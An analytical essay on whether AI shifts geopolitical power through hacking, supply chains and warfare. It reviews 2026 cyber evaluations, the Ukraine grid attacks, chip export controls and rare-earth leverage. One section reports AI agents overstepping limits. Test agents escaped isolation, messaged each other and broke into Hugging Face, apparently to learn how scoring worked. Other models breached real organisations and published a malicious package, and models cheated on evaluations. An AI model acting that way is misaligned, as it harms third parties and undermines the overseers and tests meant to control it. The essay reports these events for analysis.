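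Cheating could also make the scores overstate skill. In July 2026, AISI reported cheating behaviour in all its evaluations of cyber capability. *AgentCyberRange* (2026), a separate benchmark published a month earlier, found that frontier systems could complete a fair share of realistic attack tasks, including some that required spreading through an internal network, but were "not yet reliable end-to-end attackers."

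Specialists disagree about whether progress broke from its earlier trend in 2026. AISI estimates the length of the hacking tasks that the best models complete 80% of the time, measured by how long a human expert would need. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 every 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then beat both trends, and Mythos Preview completed all six of AISI's longest tasks on every attempt. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, says the latest models are in line with long-term trends. It cites a 2025 forecast of scores on a software engineering test, which turned out about right. But a model can improve faster at hacking, which AISI measured directly, than at ordinary programming. On either account, a test that a model fails may be too easy for its successor a year later.

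### OpenAI's Critical rating

The simulated networks contain flaws planted by their designers, whereas real infrastructure runs on software with flaws that nobody has found yet. OpenAI's highest cyber rating is based on the ability to find such flaws. In August 2026, OpenAI said it could not rule out that its next model had reached the "Critical" level of its Preparedness Framework, the company's system for rating dangerous capabilities. It had rated earlier models no higher than "High". On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) concluded that GPT-6 Astra had reached Critical. OpenAI means by this that Astra, given suitable tools and access, can find unknown flaws in a wide range of well-protected systems and work out how to use them without human direction. OpenAI released the model two days later, with stronger safeguards against misuse.

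OpenAI was rating its own product, but an outside firm's results broadly support its rating. Irregular, a security-testing company that worked with OpenAI on the evaluation, gave Astra 226 challenges on real, current software and hardware, with no planted flaws or prepared attack routes. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 86, while its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, solved 34.

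| Irregular's difficulty level | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0 | 0 |

The difficulty labels are Irregular's predictions, and they are a rough guide, since both models did better on the hard challenges than on the medium ones. The zero in the last row is probably more meaningful. Irregular adds that Astra could not successfully attack fully hardened targets. This is consistent with OpenAI's claim about "well-protected" systems only if fully hardened targets are much more secure.

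The flaws that Irregular describes were in a widely used database, a browser and a phone. An attacker might use any of these flaws to get into a power company's office network, but would not learn from them how to open a circuit breaker. The browser attack worked only because the testers had switched off one of the browser's normal protections.

In Irregular's short tasks, Astra scored 100% on exploiting vulnerabilities, up from 85% for the older model, Sol, but its score for evading detection was 52%, against 51% for Sol. The evasion score may be the most revealing result, because an attacker with a supply of unknown flaws can do a lot in an hour but has to stay hidden to hold infrastructure at risk for months.

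### The intrusions of 2026

AI agents have also entered real systems without permission. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. METR investigated in August and found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. They seem to have been looking mainly for information on how the test's scoring worked.

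At the end of the same month, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had breached three real organisations during tests it had set up wrongly. Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that ran on 15 systems, according to the Anadolu Agency.

AISI had its own incident while comparing two cyber ranges, using seven models and 122 runs in total. Agents took what it calls sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. In October, AISI published a follow-up on why Mythos 5 had attempted a *supply-chain attack*, in which an attacker tampers with software that other people will install. By then, AISI had also found that Astra made unsanctioned attacks of this kind in simulations more often than OpenAI's earlier models did.

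Of the four levels, these cases mostly illustrate getting in. The agents reached computers at companies and other organisations, but nobody reported that they had stopped a physical process, kept access for later use or made a demand. Hugging Face matters to AI developers, but an outage there would not cut off a city's water. The malicious package could have enabled disruption if the 15 systems it reached had included ones that infrastructure depends on, though the model would first have had to know which ones those were.

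These intrusions do not establish the limit of what AI can do, because they were accidents and the agents had no instructions to attack infrastructure. A government that wanted to attack infrastructure would choose its targets, remove the safeguards and add its own intelligence about the plant. It would also keep quiet, so the public record contains the accidents and few of the successes. A model may need little persuasion to take part. *Sovereign by necessity?* describes an earlier campaign in which the operators built their system around a commercial coding agent and told the model it was doing defensive testing.

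But accidents like these count against one part of the case for dominance, because a developer whose agents attack the wrong company during an exercise cannot promise a government that they will attack only the intended power station.

### What happened to Ukraine's grid

Hackers have caused blackouts without advanced AI, and the effects were surprisingly small. In *The Subversive Trilemma* (2021), Maschmeyer used interviews, leaked documents and forensic reports to study five cyber operations against Ukraine that investigators attribute to Russian-sponsored groups. He argues that hacking resembles spying and sabotage more than bombing, because the attacker has to secretly turn the victim's own systems against the victim.

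This creates a trade-off between speed, intensity and control, which Maschmeyer calls a trilemma because an attacker can maximise at most two of the three. *Speed* is how soon the operation produces an effect. *Intensity* is how severe the effect is and how many targets it hits. *Control* is how well the attacker commands the system he has entered and the consequences of what he does there. An attacker who hurries makes mistakes and loses control. One who wants a bigger effect has to enter more systems, or more sensitive ones, which raises the risk of discovery. Working more carefully lowers that risk but takes longer.

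| Operation | Preparation | Effect | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Election commission, 2014 | 2 to 3 months | Disrupted the commission's computers | Staff restored them from backups before the vote |
| Power grid, 2015 | 19 months | 230,000 people lost power | Power back within six hours |
| Power grid, 2016 | 31 months | 202.9 megawatts lost near Kyiv | Power back within 75 minutes |
| NotPetya, 2017 | 6 months | Destroyed data on an estimated 500,000 computers in Ukraine | Spread to 65 countries |
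| BadRabbit, 2017 | 12 months | Locked computers at about 200 targets | Brief and reversible disruption |

The first grid attack began in May 2014, when a group known as Sandworm sent deceptive emails to employees of Ukrainian energy companies. After someone opened one, the hackers needed another five months to find a way into the industrial controls and 14 more to learn how to operate them. On 23 December 2015 they disconnected about 30 substations in western Ukraine. Employees at the Soviet-era installations switched to manual control and restored power within six hours. Fewer than 1% of Ukrainians lost power, and the lost electricity was about 0.015% of the country's daily energy consumption.

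Sandworm spent another year preparing a more ambitious attack. Its new software could in theory have damaged equipment and caused outages that lasted days. Shortly before midnight on 17 December 2016, the attack took a substation near Kyiv offline. Maschmeyer estimates that the lost power would on average supply around 600,000 Ukrainian households, though this is not a count of those cut off that night. The part of the software meant to cause lasting damage failed because the hackers had got the machines' addresses wrong. The operators had learned from the year before and restored power by hand in 75 minutes.

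Maschmeyer judges that NotPetya was the only one of the five operations that measurably shifted the balance of power in Russia's favour. Sandworm hid the program in an update to popular accounting software, and it cost Ukraine about 0.5% of its gross domestic product in 2017. But the hackers could not control its spread, and it also hit Rosneft, the Russian state oil company. The United States responded with sanctions, and Ukraine did not change its policy towards the European Union. In their next operation, BadRabbit, the same hackers took twice as long and kept control of the spread, but caused only trivial disruption.

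The five cases fit Maschmeyer's theory but can't prove it, because they come from one conflict and the same group carried out most of them. He also counts the 2016 attack as more intense than the 2015 one because of what the software could have done, although the outage was much shorter. A skeptic could say that Sandworm spent 31 months on the 2016 attack and then made a careless mistake that a better team would have caught.

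Maschmeyer writes in Lawfare that the full-scale war that began in 2022 largely confirms his expectations. Lawfare's *Cyber Conflict and Subversion in the Russia-Ukraine War* lists four exceptions to the general rule that cyber operations achieved little: the AcidRain malware, the disruption of the telecom company Ukrtelecom, the sabotage of the power grid in September 2022, and the catastrophic outage at the mobile operator Kyivstar in 2023. It suggests that hackers are getting better results by combining their work with older forms of subversion. If so, even an attacker with excellent AI may be limited by a lack of agents on the ground.

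### Whether AI loosens the trade-off

Maschmeyer briefly considered AI in 2021. He thought it might help attackers map networks and direct their software, giving them better control over operations that spread widely, but that it would also help defenders detect intrusions. He concluded that the trilemma would probably remain relevant. The models of 2026 are far more capable than any available then, so each part of the trade-off should be reexamined.

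Speed has the most room to improve. In its first grid attack, Sandworm took five months to reach the controls and another 14 to learn how they worked. An AI that could reach the controls instantly would have shortened the operation by only about a quarter. Learning the plant faster would save more time, and much of that work consists of reading manuals, studying screens and working out what each command does. If the AI also did this work ten times as fast, the 19 months would fall to about six weeks.

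This would affect when states could use such attacks, as well as how often. Replying to Healey (2022), who thought the theory ignored several key factors, Maschmeyer (2022) argued that cyber operations become less effective the more important and urgent the goal is. A government that starts preparing when a crisis breaks out is usually too late, but it might be in time if preparation took six weeks.

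Better AI could also reduce mistakes. A patient tester with a copy of the equipment should have found Sandworm's wrong addresses in 2016. Generous, Cook and Pruet, three researchers with ties to Los Alamos National Laboratory, point out in *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI* (2025) that AI makes it worthwhile to try thousands of ideas that each have a tiny chance of success, provided that checking them takes few resources. Searching for software flaws often meets this condition, because an attacker can run the program on his own machine and see whether it breaks. Attacking a particular substation usually doesn't, because the attacker has to test either on a replica, which requires knowing exactly what is in the substation, or on the real one, where a failure may give him away.

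Intensity is harder to increase without losing secrecy. The 2015 attack affected under 1% of the population, so blacking out half the country would have taken more than 50 operations of that size. No government has 50 spare teams like Sandworm, but one could run 50 copies of a model. If each intrusion independently had a 5% chance of discovery, all 50 would stay hidden only about 8% of the time (0.95^50), and one discovery could prompt every utility in the country to search its systems. An attacker would need a model much better at hiding, and Irregular's evasion scores show no sign of one yet.

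However, discovering an intrusion helps only if someone acts on it. All the companies hit in 2015 had found the intruders months before the blackout, but none reported them or did anything about them. Even an AI that was easy to detect would have plenty of time if defenders ignored the warning.

AI could make hacking more useful for coercion. Until now, a hacker who revealed his access risked losing it permanently. An attacker whose AI could find new flaws faster than the victim could fix them would not need to protect any particular one. He could show that he was inside, let the victim remove him, and soon return by another route. The threat would then rest on his known ability to get in, much as an air force's threat rests on its ability to return. He would need a lasting lead over the defenders, and the victim would still have to believe that he would stop if it complied.

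None of this would have helped Sandworm against the hand-operated switches, which software cannot operate. Manual control ended both blackouts. The damage a future attacker could do therefore depends partly on whether utilities keep enough trained staff and manual equipment to run without computers, or cut them to save money.

For now, the case that AI would shift power greatly is strongest for breaking into infrastructure systems. It is plausible for disrupting them where security is poor or operators cannot run them by hand, and weaker for lasting threats. AI hacking hardly helps an attacker run another country's infrastructure, because that country's workers can walk out or shut it down. An AI company that a utility has hired to operate its systems does have power over them, but that power comes from the contract.

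### Who can patch first

A model that finds flaws for an attacker can find the same flaws for the owner, who has the advantage of being able to read the source code, test the system openly and take as long as necessary. AISI reports that when its engineers pointed several frontier models at their own cloud platform, every model found problems worth fixing. The British government has begun testing such models in its own cyber defence. *When AI Leaves the Lab* (DSIT and NCSC, 2026) explains that it is doing so because tests in artificial environments reveal only so much.

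Whether attackers or defenders gain more depends heavily on who gets the best model first. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026, it gave access only to selected organisations through Project Glasswing, which ARY News' *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* describes as a testing alliance with rival laboratories and companies. The model could reportedly find thousands of unknown flaws in widely used software. Anthropic restricted access so that defenders could fix these flaws before attackers had a comparable model.

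The restriction also meant that Anthropic, a private company, decided who could patch first. This gave it a form of leverage, because those without access stayed exposed for longer. Central banks, most government agencies and makers of industrial control equipment were reportedly among those left out at first. Frederick Kempe, president of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, wrote that central bankers and finance officials at the International Monetary Fund and World Bank spring meetings raised Mythos with him and his colleagues as often as they raised slow growth or debt. He considered Mythos a more consequential geopolitical warning than the war with Iran.

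There is no sign that Anthropic used access to extract political concessions, and competition from other suppliers would have limited its ability to do so. A senior American official told Kempe that OpenAI and Google were not far behind with similar capabilities. OpenAI later set up its own programme, Daybreak, which according to Mathrubhumi gives vetted defenders and infrastructure maintainers a less restricted version of Astra. An organisation that one supplier rejects can apply to another, unless both suppliers answer to the same government.

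Excluded organisations also benefit from other people's patches. If a Glasswing member finds a flaw in a common browser and its maker fixes it, everyone who installs the update is safer. Exclusion does most harm to organisations with unusual software, such as a national payment system or the controls of a particular dam, because outsiders are unlikely to examine it for them. Members' advantage is also temporary. AISI describes the months by which open-weight models trail closed ones as time for defenders to prepare. Once the open models catch up, both excluded defenders and attackers can download a similar model.

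Owners of industrial equipment may not be able to use those months. Power stations and chemical plants run around the clock, so their engineers may have to wait for a planned shutdown to update software, test it against every connected machine and prove that the safety systems still work. Some controllers stay in service for decades, and their makers may have stopped issuing updates or gone out of business. The owner might then have to replace the equipment or isolate it from the network. If an AI found a thousand flaws in such a plant in one night, the owner would need years to deal with them, and an attacker could exploit any that remained. However, these older plants often have hand-operated switches, so an attacker who broke in easily might still struggle to keep them switched off.

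### Why the attacker is exposed too

A country that leads in AI probably has more of its own infrastructure online than its rivals do, and they often run the same operating systems, databases and industrial controllers. A government that finds a flaw in a widely used controller and keeps it secret for an attack leaves its own power stations open to anyone else who finds it. If it fixes the flaw at home, thousands of private companies have to install the update, and a rival can compare the old version with the new one to see what changed.

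Malware can also spread to the attacker's own country. Maschmeyer reports that 65% of the victims of the BadRabbit malware were in Russia, whose own services had most likely sponsored the hackers. Stuxnet, which sabotaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, spread so far beyond its target that a security company in Belarus discovered it. Banks, shipping lines and cloud providers serve customers on both sides of most conflicts, so an attacker that brings one down may cut off its own trade.

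The leader's AI also depends on infrastructure networks. A data centre needs a steady supply of electricity, cooling and communications, and a weaker rival doesn't have to match the leader's best model to attack the substation that powers it. The rival could use an older model, a human team or a bomb.

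## Leverage over supply chains

A government can also cut a rival off by refusing to sell it something it needs, which requires no hacking. Whether this hurts depends on how soon the rival can buy the thing elsewhere, make it at home or learn to do without it.

### Unequal dependence and networks

In the classic account, *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade*, the economist Hirschman (1945) argued that trade gives a country power when its partner needs the trade more than it does. In the late 1930s Germany took more than half of Bulgaria's exports, while Bulgaria supplied less than 2% of Germany's imports. If the trade had stopped, most Germans would hardly have noticed, but Bulgarian farmers would have lost their main customer.

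Three decades later, Hirschman (1978), in *Beyond asymmetry*, criticised his own book for leaving out the counter-forces that unequal dependence provokes. A dependent country has a strong motive to find other partners, and its officials think about the problem far more than the larger country's officials do. The economist Barry Eichengreen, writing on interest.co.nz, sees the same response today in countries that stockpile rare earths, trade more with friendly suppliers and try to make their own chips.

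Leverage can also come from a position in a network. Farrell and Newman (2019), in *Weaponized Interdependence*, observe that large networks tend to develop hubs, which have far more connections than other points. A state with legal authority over a hub can watch what passes through it, which they call the *panopticon effect*, or cut others off from it, which they call the *chokepoint effect*. Drezner (2020), in *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence*, briefly defines *weaponized interdependence* as the use of such a position to gain a bargaining advantage.

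A government can exploit a network hub only if it has the authority to give the hub's operator orders. Farrell and Newman illustrate this with two networks. In the messaging system banks use to arrange international transfers, the United States and its allies could both monitor other countries and exclude them, as long as they all agreed. On the internet, Washington could monitor others without its allies' consent, but it lacked the domestic institutions to demand another country's exclusion. The liberal theorists whom Farrell and Newman criticise, among them Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye, argue that dependence usually runs both ways and that other hubs appear over time.

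An AI company that runs its model on its own servers is a hub of this kind, because it can see its customers' requests and refuse them. A foreign ministry that drafted its negotiating positions with an American model would risk revealing them to the company, which is a risk that tariffs don't pose. The company can no longer see a customer's requests once the customer runs its own copy of the model, as happened when Anthropic delivered Claude Gov.

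AI could also help a government find chokepoints that nobody has noticed. Manufacturers often don't know who supplies their suppliers, and tracing one part back to its source means matching customs records, parts lists and company accounts in several languages. A model could do this for thousands of products at once. The government would still need authority over the supplier it found, and manufacturers could run the same search first, with better records.

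### Withdrawing models and services

In August 2026, OpenAI proposed to stop supplying its models to Cursor, a popular programming tool that lets users choose between models from several companies. SpaceX had just bought Cursor, and OpenAI said in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026) that it could not be confident SpaceX would keep to OpenAI's terms of service, because Elon Musk's companies had broken them before. Cursor's access would end on 12 November, after 76 days' notice, the longest the contract allowed, and OpenAI would supply no new models in the meantime.

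Cursor's users could keep using the supported OpenAI models through their own OpenAI accounts, according to IDC's *OpenAI's Cursor Withdrawal Heats Up the Battle for Agentic Coding* (2026). They could also choose another company's model inside Cursor, or SpaceX's own Grok. Cursor mainly stood to lose future models, such as Astra, that competing tools could offer.

OpenAI's threat to withdraw its models from the tool now called Grok Build lasted three months. It let the deadline pass, and on 2 December it signed a new agreement that keeps its models in the tool and adds Astra. The Standard's *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* reports that OpenAI obtained stronger protections over how its models and their outputs are used. The companies have not published the financial terms, so outsiders can't tell which gave up more. Clubic's *OpenAI fait volte-face*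 relays two guesses by TechCrunch, that OpenAI wanted the revenue before its stock-market listing and that SpaceX hoped to rent it data centres. If those guesses are right, each company could have withheld something the other wanted.

Bans on whole countries have run into the same difficulty. OpenAI blocked access from China in July 2024, and in September 2025 Anthropic barred companies with majority Chinese owners, wherever they operated. Those customers could turn to Chinese models such as Alibaba's Qwen or DeepSeek, which were about seven months behind the best American ones, according to Epoch AI's figures. If the White House is right that Moonshot AI distilled Anthropic's model Fable, the ban also failed to keep that model from a Chinese competitor.

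Smaller countries are more vulnerable. In *The AI Balance of Power*, an essay for the Council on Foreign Relations, Segal warns that AI companies could cut weaker states off from data, compute or models in a dispute over taxes or content moderation. Such a state could download an open-weight model, but it may also depend on an American cloud company for the chips to run it. It would also have to rebuild whatever it had connected to the old model. Even the Pentagon, which had money and several willing suppliers, needed seven months to stop using Claude.

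Most customers who lost access today would therefore need months of work to switch to a somewhat worse model. The threat of being cut off would become much more serious if the best model pulled far ahead of the second best, or if developers stopped publishing weights.

### What AI itself depends on

An AI developer is a customer as well as a supplier. The table lists five of the inputs it relies on, with rough shares and times.

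| Input | Who holds it | Approximate share | Time to replace it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest circuits on chips | ASML, in the Netherlands | All | A decade or more |
| Plants that make the most advanced chips | TSMC, mostly in Taiwan | About 90% | Four to five years for a firm that knows the process, longer for a newcomer |
| High-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to AI chips | SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea, Micron in the United States | Nearly all | Two to three years for these firms to add a plant, five or more for a newcomer |
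| Refined rare earths and the magnets made from them | China | About 90% or more | Several years, or over a decade with a new mine |
| Electricity | No single holder, since each site depends on its local grid | None | Months for generators on site, several years for large power stations and lines |

These time estimates are based on past projects and could be off by years. ASML shipped its first prototypes of these machines in 2006, but chipmakers began using them in volume production only around 2019. TSMC announced its first advanced plant in Arizona in 2020 and reached volume production there at the end of 2024, although it already knew how to make the chips.

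China's share of rare-earth refining is also uncertain. Freedom Bunker's *Beijing Halts Critical Minerals Ban To Avoid US Escalation* (2026) puts it at 91%, along with 94% of magnet production. Exame's *China dá mais dois meses de trégua aos EUA* (2026) puts China's share of refining capacity at about 70%. Buyers would run short in either case if China stopped selling, but 30% of world capacity outside China could keep far more essential factories running than 9% could. AI needs these magnets indirectly, for chipmaking machines, hard drives and cooling fans, and robots would need many more.

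No country controls the whole chip supply chain. TSMC makes Nvidia's H200 in Taiwan, although Washington controls the chip as an American product. The United States can restrict foreign-made equipment and chips that contain American technology, but in practice it needs the Dutch, Taiwanese and South Korean governments to cooperate. Farrell and Newman attach the same qualification to the banking network, where allies also have to agree.

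A shortage of electricity can make all the other inputs useless, but this is easy to overlook because nobody can embargo electricity from abroad. Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China* reported that most of the licensed chips had to stay in Hong Kong, which could not power them. An H200 draws up to 700 watts, so the roughly 600,000 that had accumulated there by November 2026 could draw about 420 megawatts, excluding cooling.

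### American controls on AI chips

The United States began restricting exports of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022 and named no concession that would end the controls. They were meant to deny China computing power for weapons, intelligence and advanced AI, so they can succeed by slowing China down even if Beijing never changes its policies.

Buyers and sellers both adapted. Nvidia designed weaker chips that fell just under the limits, until Washington lowered the limits. Barik explains in *Why US is tightening AI chip restrictions amid the Nvidia-China controversy* that Chinese companies got computing power without importing the chips by renting servers in countries such as Malaysia and Singapore. He also mentions recent research into whether DeepSeek and Moonshot AI have already gained access to Nvidia's restricted Blackwell chips.

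The US government then loosened the controls itself. In December 2025, after a meeting with Xi Jinping, President Trump said that Nvidia could sell the H200, by then an older design, to approved Chinese customers. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* describes the rule that followed in January 2026, under which the Commerce Department would judge each application separately instead of presuming refusal. Nvidia could ship to China at most half the volume it sold to American customers for use in the United States. An independent US laboratory had to test the chips, and the government charged a 25% tariff when they entered the country from Taiwan.

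The argument for selling was also about leverage. Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, had argued that keeping American chipmakers out of China would help their Chinese competitors. Under that reasoning, if China builds its AI on Nvidia's chips, Washington can still cut it off later. The argument for refusing is that the chips would strengthen China's AI in the meantime. Both arguments are coherent, but a government can't fully act on both, and American policy alternated between them. Eastland and Ford report in *US approved AI chip sales for China firms, including Tencent, Alibaba* that the Commerce Department let Tencent buy 150,000 AI chips, although the Pentagon had listed it as a military-linked company since January 2025.

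Chinese demand for American AI chips was very large. Mathur's *Nvidia and AMD cleared for massive AI chip exports to China* cites congressional committee figures showing that American chip companies asked to sell 3.4 million AI chips to China between December 2025 and May 2026, and that the government approved 879,868, about a quarter. Few of the approved chips had arrived by July, when a senior Commerce official told Congress that H200 exports had so far been "minimal", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026).

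By then the main obstacle was Beijing, which wanted Chinese companies to buy Chinese chips and licensed H200 imports case by case. James (2026) reports in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* that ByteDance and Tencent received their first deliveries in August but had to keep most of their allowance, up to 100,000 chips each, outside the mainland. He judged that domestic chips had already taken the market. Several large internet companies had obtained about 10,000 H200s each by November, when Nvidia announced it had stopped shipping its licensed chips to China. Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China* notes that the company gave no reason and did not say whether it would resume.

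Nvidia reported $2.4 billion of licensed sales to China for the quarter that ended on 25 October. If those sales included all 600,000 stored chips, the average price would be at most $4,000 per chip, a small fraction of an H200's price. Either the estimate of the stockpile is too high, or most of those chips were not included in that quarter's sales.

On 16 November the Commerce Department introduced a rule to limit Chinese-owned companies' use of rented servers. It requires a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre in the world that will give these companies more than a set amount of computing power. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* puts the threshold at the equivalent of about 750 of Nvidia's H100 or H200 chips. Shipments to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil now need licences as well, with an exception for American companies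 that report what they send. Data centres have to investigate who owns their customers, so enforcing this chokepoint also creates a panopticon effect by telling Washington more about who is using its chips.

It is hard to establish how much the controls have slowed China. According to Segal, the United States had about 75% of the world's GPU cluster performance in May 2025 and China had 15%, but American companies also spend far more, so the controls may not explain the whole gap. Despite its large shortage of chips, China's best models are only a short time behind the best American ones. A chip shortage may matter more later, when a country wants to run millions of copies of a good model.

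Beijing has left hundreds of thousands of good chips in a warehouse, which also suggests that it doesn't expect a few months' lead in AI to decide everything. The Chinese leadership seems to consider dependence on Nvidia more dangerous than slower progress, or to think its own chips will soon be good enough.

### China's rare-earth controls

China has used its control of rare earth supplies as leverage. On 4 April 2025, two days after Trump announced sweeping tariffs, it began to require an export licence for seven rare earths. They include dysprosium and terbium, which keep strong magnets working at high temperatures. Shipments slowed, and within weeks some carmakers ran short. Ford closed a factory in Chicago for a week in May.

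The two governments negotiated in Geneva and London that spring. China promised to speed up licences, and by early July the United States had lifted restrictions on chip-design software exports to China. It had imposed them only in May, during the licence dispute, so lifting them returned both sides roughly to where they had been.

In October 2025 China added five more elements to its export controls, along with some processing technology and battery materials. For the first time it also claimed authority over goods made abroad with Chinese rare earths. Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026) points out that the United States had long applied the same kind of rule to semiconductors. Case-by-case licensing also lets Chinese officials learn who is buying each shipment and for what purpose.

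Trump threatened an extra 100% tariff in response. He and Xi then met in South Korea, and in November the two sides paused most of the new measures for a year. According to Exame, China also agreed to issue general licences for gallium, germanium, antimony and graphite, and the United States agreed not to impose the 100% tariff. The United States suspended a six-week-old rule that had extended its export blacklist to subsidiaries, and it cut an existing tariff by ten percentage points.

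Apart from that cut, China mostly got the United States to withdraw measures it had recently imposed or only threatened. The chip controls of 2022 and 2023 stayed in force. Trump relaxed the rules on the H200 a month later. Fear of another rare-earth shortage may have influenced him, but Huang had been lobbying for this for months.

Kranz (2026), in *Tradeable Import Certificates for Strategic Supply Security*, offers a bargaining model that helps explain why China got results so quickly. In his model, the concession that one country can extract by threatening a trade crisis depends on four things:

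- how politically visible each side's shortages would be;
- how reliably other countries could supply the goods;
- how much the two countries depend on each other's trade;
- how strongly each side's norms forbid yielding to coercion.

Voters notice when a car factory closes for lack of magnets, and nobody outside China could replace the magnets in time. A shortage of AI chips mostly delays a laboratory's next model or makes it smaller, which voters don't see. China also had its own, inferior chips to fall back on.

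Mutual dependence explains why neither side has pressed further. On 9 November 2026 China extended the pause on its October controls by two months, to 10 January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January*. A week later the United States introduced its rule on rented servers, and Beijing threatened countermeasures. It then extended another suspension, of its ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States, until 27 January, as Open Magazine's *China extends critical mineral export restrictions suspension to US until January 2027* reports. An economist quoted in NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War* thinks that China needs to stop American export controls from escalating, and NDTV adds that new rare-earth controls would end the truce. China still requires licences for the original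 seven elements, so it can tighten supply without announcing anything.

The United States is trying to end its dependence on Chinese rare earths, as Hirschman's later work would predict. In 2025 the Pentagon bought a stake in MP Materials, which owns the country's main rare-earth mine, and guaranteed it a minimum price. Without such a guarantee, China could end an embargo and bankrupt the new producers by selling cheaply. Beijing's limits on H200 imports protect Chinese chipmakers from competition in much the same way. Trump said in November 2026 that the United States would "catch" China in rare earths within ten months. Freedom Bunker considers this too optimistic and expects China to dominate the supply chain until at least 2030.

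### How much of the wait AI could remove

Suppose a country has six months' stock of an imported material and needs three years to build a substitute supply. If the seller stops shipments, the country runs out after six months and goes without for another 30. If AI halves the building time to 18 months, the country goes without for 12 months, 60% less time than before, because the stock still lasts six months.

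Whether AI could halve the three years depends on what work fills them. Some of it is intellectual, such as choosing a material, designing a process and interpreting tests. The rest involves permits, concrete and machinery. The invented figures below illustrate how the two kinds of delay combine.

| Stage | Months without AI | Months with AI | What AI cannot hurry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | 9 | 1 | Very little |
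| Testing | 9 | 5 | Tests of heat and wear that have to run for months |
| Permits | 6 | 6 | Hearings, officials and courts |
| Construction | 12 | 12 | Deliveries of equipment, building work |
| Total | 36 | 24 | |
| Exposure after six months of stock | 30 | 18 | |

In this case even a very capable AI saves only a third of the time. The exposure would fall to 12 months if the government waived the six months of permits, or if engineers redesigned products to use half as much of the material, so that six months' stock lasted 12. With both measures, it would fall to six months. AI may help most with redesign, because a factory can sometimes switch to a magnet or motor that uses less of the material without waiting for a new mine.

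Finding a new material is less promising in an emergency. In 2023 Google DeepMind's GNoME, an AI system for discovering materials, predicted about 380,000 stable crystals. But a stable crystal isn't necessarily a good magnet, and someone still has to make it in a laboratory, produce it by the tonne and show that it lasts for years inside a motor. Automation could also make domestic refining cheaper and reduce its need for skilled workers, but the robots would contain rare-earth magnets until someone found a replacement.

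Chokepoints differ in how much of the delay is intellectual and how much is physical. Copying ASML's machines is largely an intellectual problem, since a rival has to rediscover how to control the light source, the mirrors and thousands of other parts. Each attempt still needs extremely precise components, so AI would not make it quick. A chip plant involves both kinds of delay, because the owner must build it and then spend months reducing the number of faulty chips. Engineers have known how to separate rare earths for decades, so the delay comes mainly from opening mines, getting permits for a polluting industry and building the plants. For power stations and transmission lines, the delay is even more physical.

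Capable AI would therefore threaten American and allied chokepoints, which depend mostly on know-how, sooner than China's, which depend mostly on mines and factories. The effect on the balance of leverage depends on who has the AI. The chip controls limit how many copies of a good model China can run to work on lithography. If the leading American developers also kept their best models private and China could build nothing similar, the United States could shorten its wait for magnets, while China would wait almost as long as before for lithography machines. If China continued to trail American models by only a few months, ASML's monopoly could end years earlier than otherwise, and the United States might still be building refineries.

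## Military advantage in conventional war

Embargoes work slowly, and a rival can often wait them out. Aschenbrenner and Amodei expect AI's largest effect on power to come from war, where the leader in AI could destroy forces that its rival would never bargain away. Most of the evidence is about conventional wars, in which nobody uses nuclear weapons.

In the RAND report *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare*, Burdette and colleagues (2026) divide warfare into four contests: quantity against quality, hiding against finding, centralised against decentralised command, and cyber offence against cyber defence. They ask how each would change if a shortage of human brainpower no longer limited armies.

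### Quantity against quality

For decades the Pentagon has bought small numbers of excellent aircraft, such as the F-35, which costs about $80 million. AI favours buying many cheaper aircraft instead, because an aircraft that flies itself needs no cockpit, ejection seat or trained pilot. An air force can store it for years like a missile and accept losing it. According to ScienceBlog's *Next War Will Be Won by Whoever Has the Most Expendable Robots*, a summary of the RAND report, a Chinese J-20 fighter with a pilot costs an estimated 4.7 times as much as a robotic fighter similar to the experimental XQ-58 Valkyrie.

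To compare many cheap aircraft with a few good ones, the RAND team uses a model that the British engineer Frederick Lanchester devised around the time of the First World War. Suppose every unit on both sides can shoot at the enemy throughout the battle. Force A then loses units at the rate b × B, where B is the number of enemy units and b is their quality, meaning how many opponents each one destroys per hour. Force B loses units at the rate a × A. As the battle goes on, a × A² − b × B² stays constant, so A wins if a × A² is the larger term. This is Lanchester's square law:

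fighting strength = quality × number²

A force's strength is the quality of its units times the square of their number, because a larger force does more damage and also spreads the enemy's fire over more targets. A hundred units of quality 9 have a strength of 9 × 100², or 90,000, the same as 300 units of quality 1. If one side buys ten cheap units of quality 1 for each of the enemy's 100 expensive ones, it has 1,000 units and a strength of a million. It destroys all of the enemy's units and loses only about 46 of its own.

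The ninefold advantage is roughly what Germany's Me 262, the first operational jet fighter, had over the propeller-driven American P-51D in 1945. The RAND team suggests that this is about as large a gap in quality as anyone can achieve against a sophisticated opponent. Much of the argument that numbers can outweigh quality depends on that limit. But Amodei's comparison of Marines with medieval swordsmen implies a far larger gap, and a country three years behind in superintelligence might no longer count as a sophisticated opponent.

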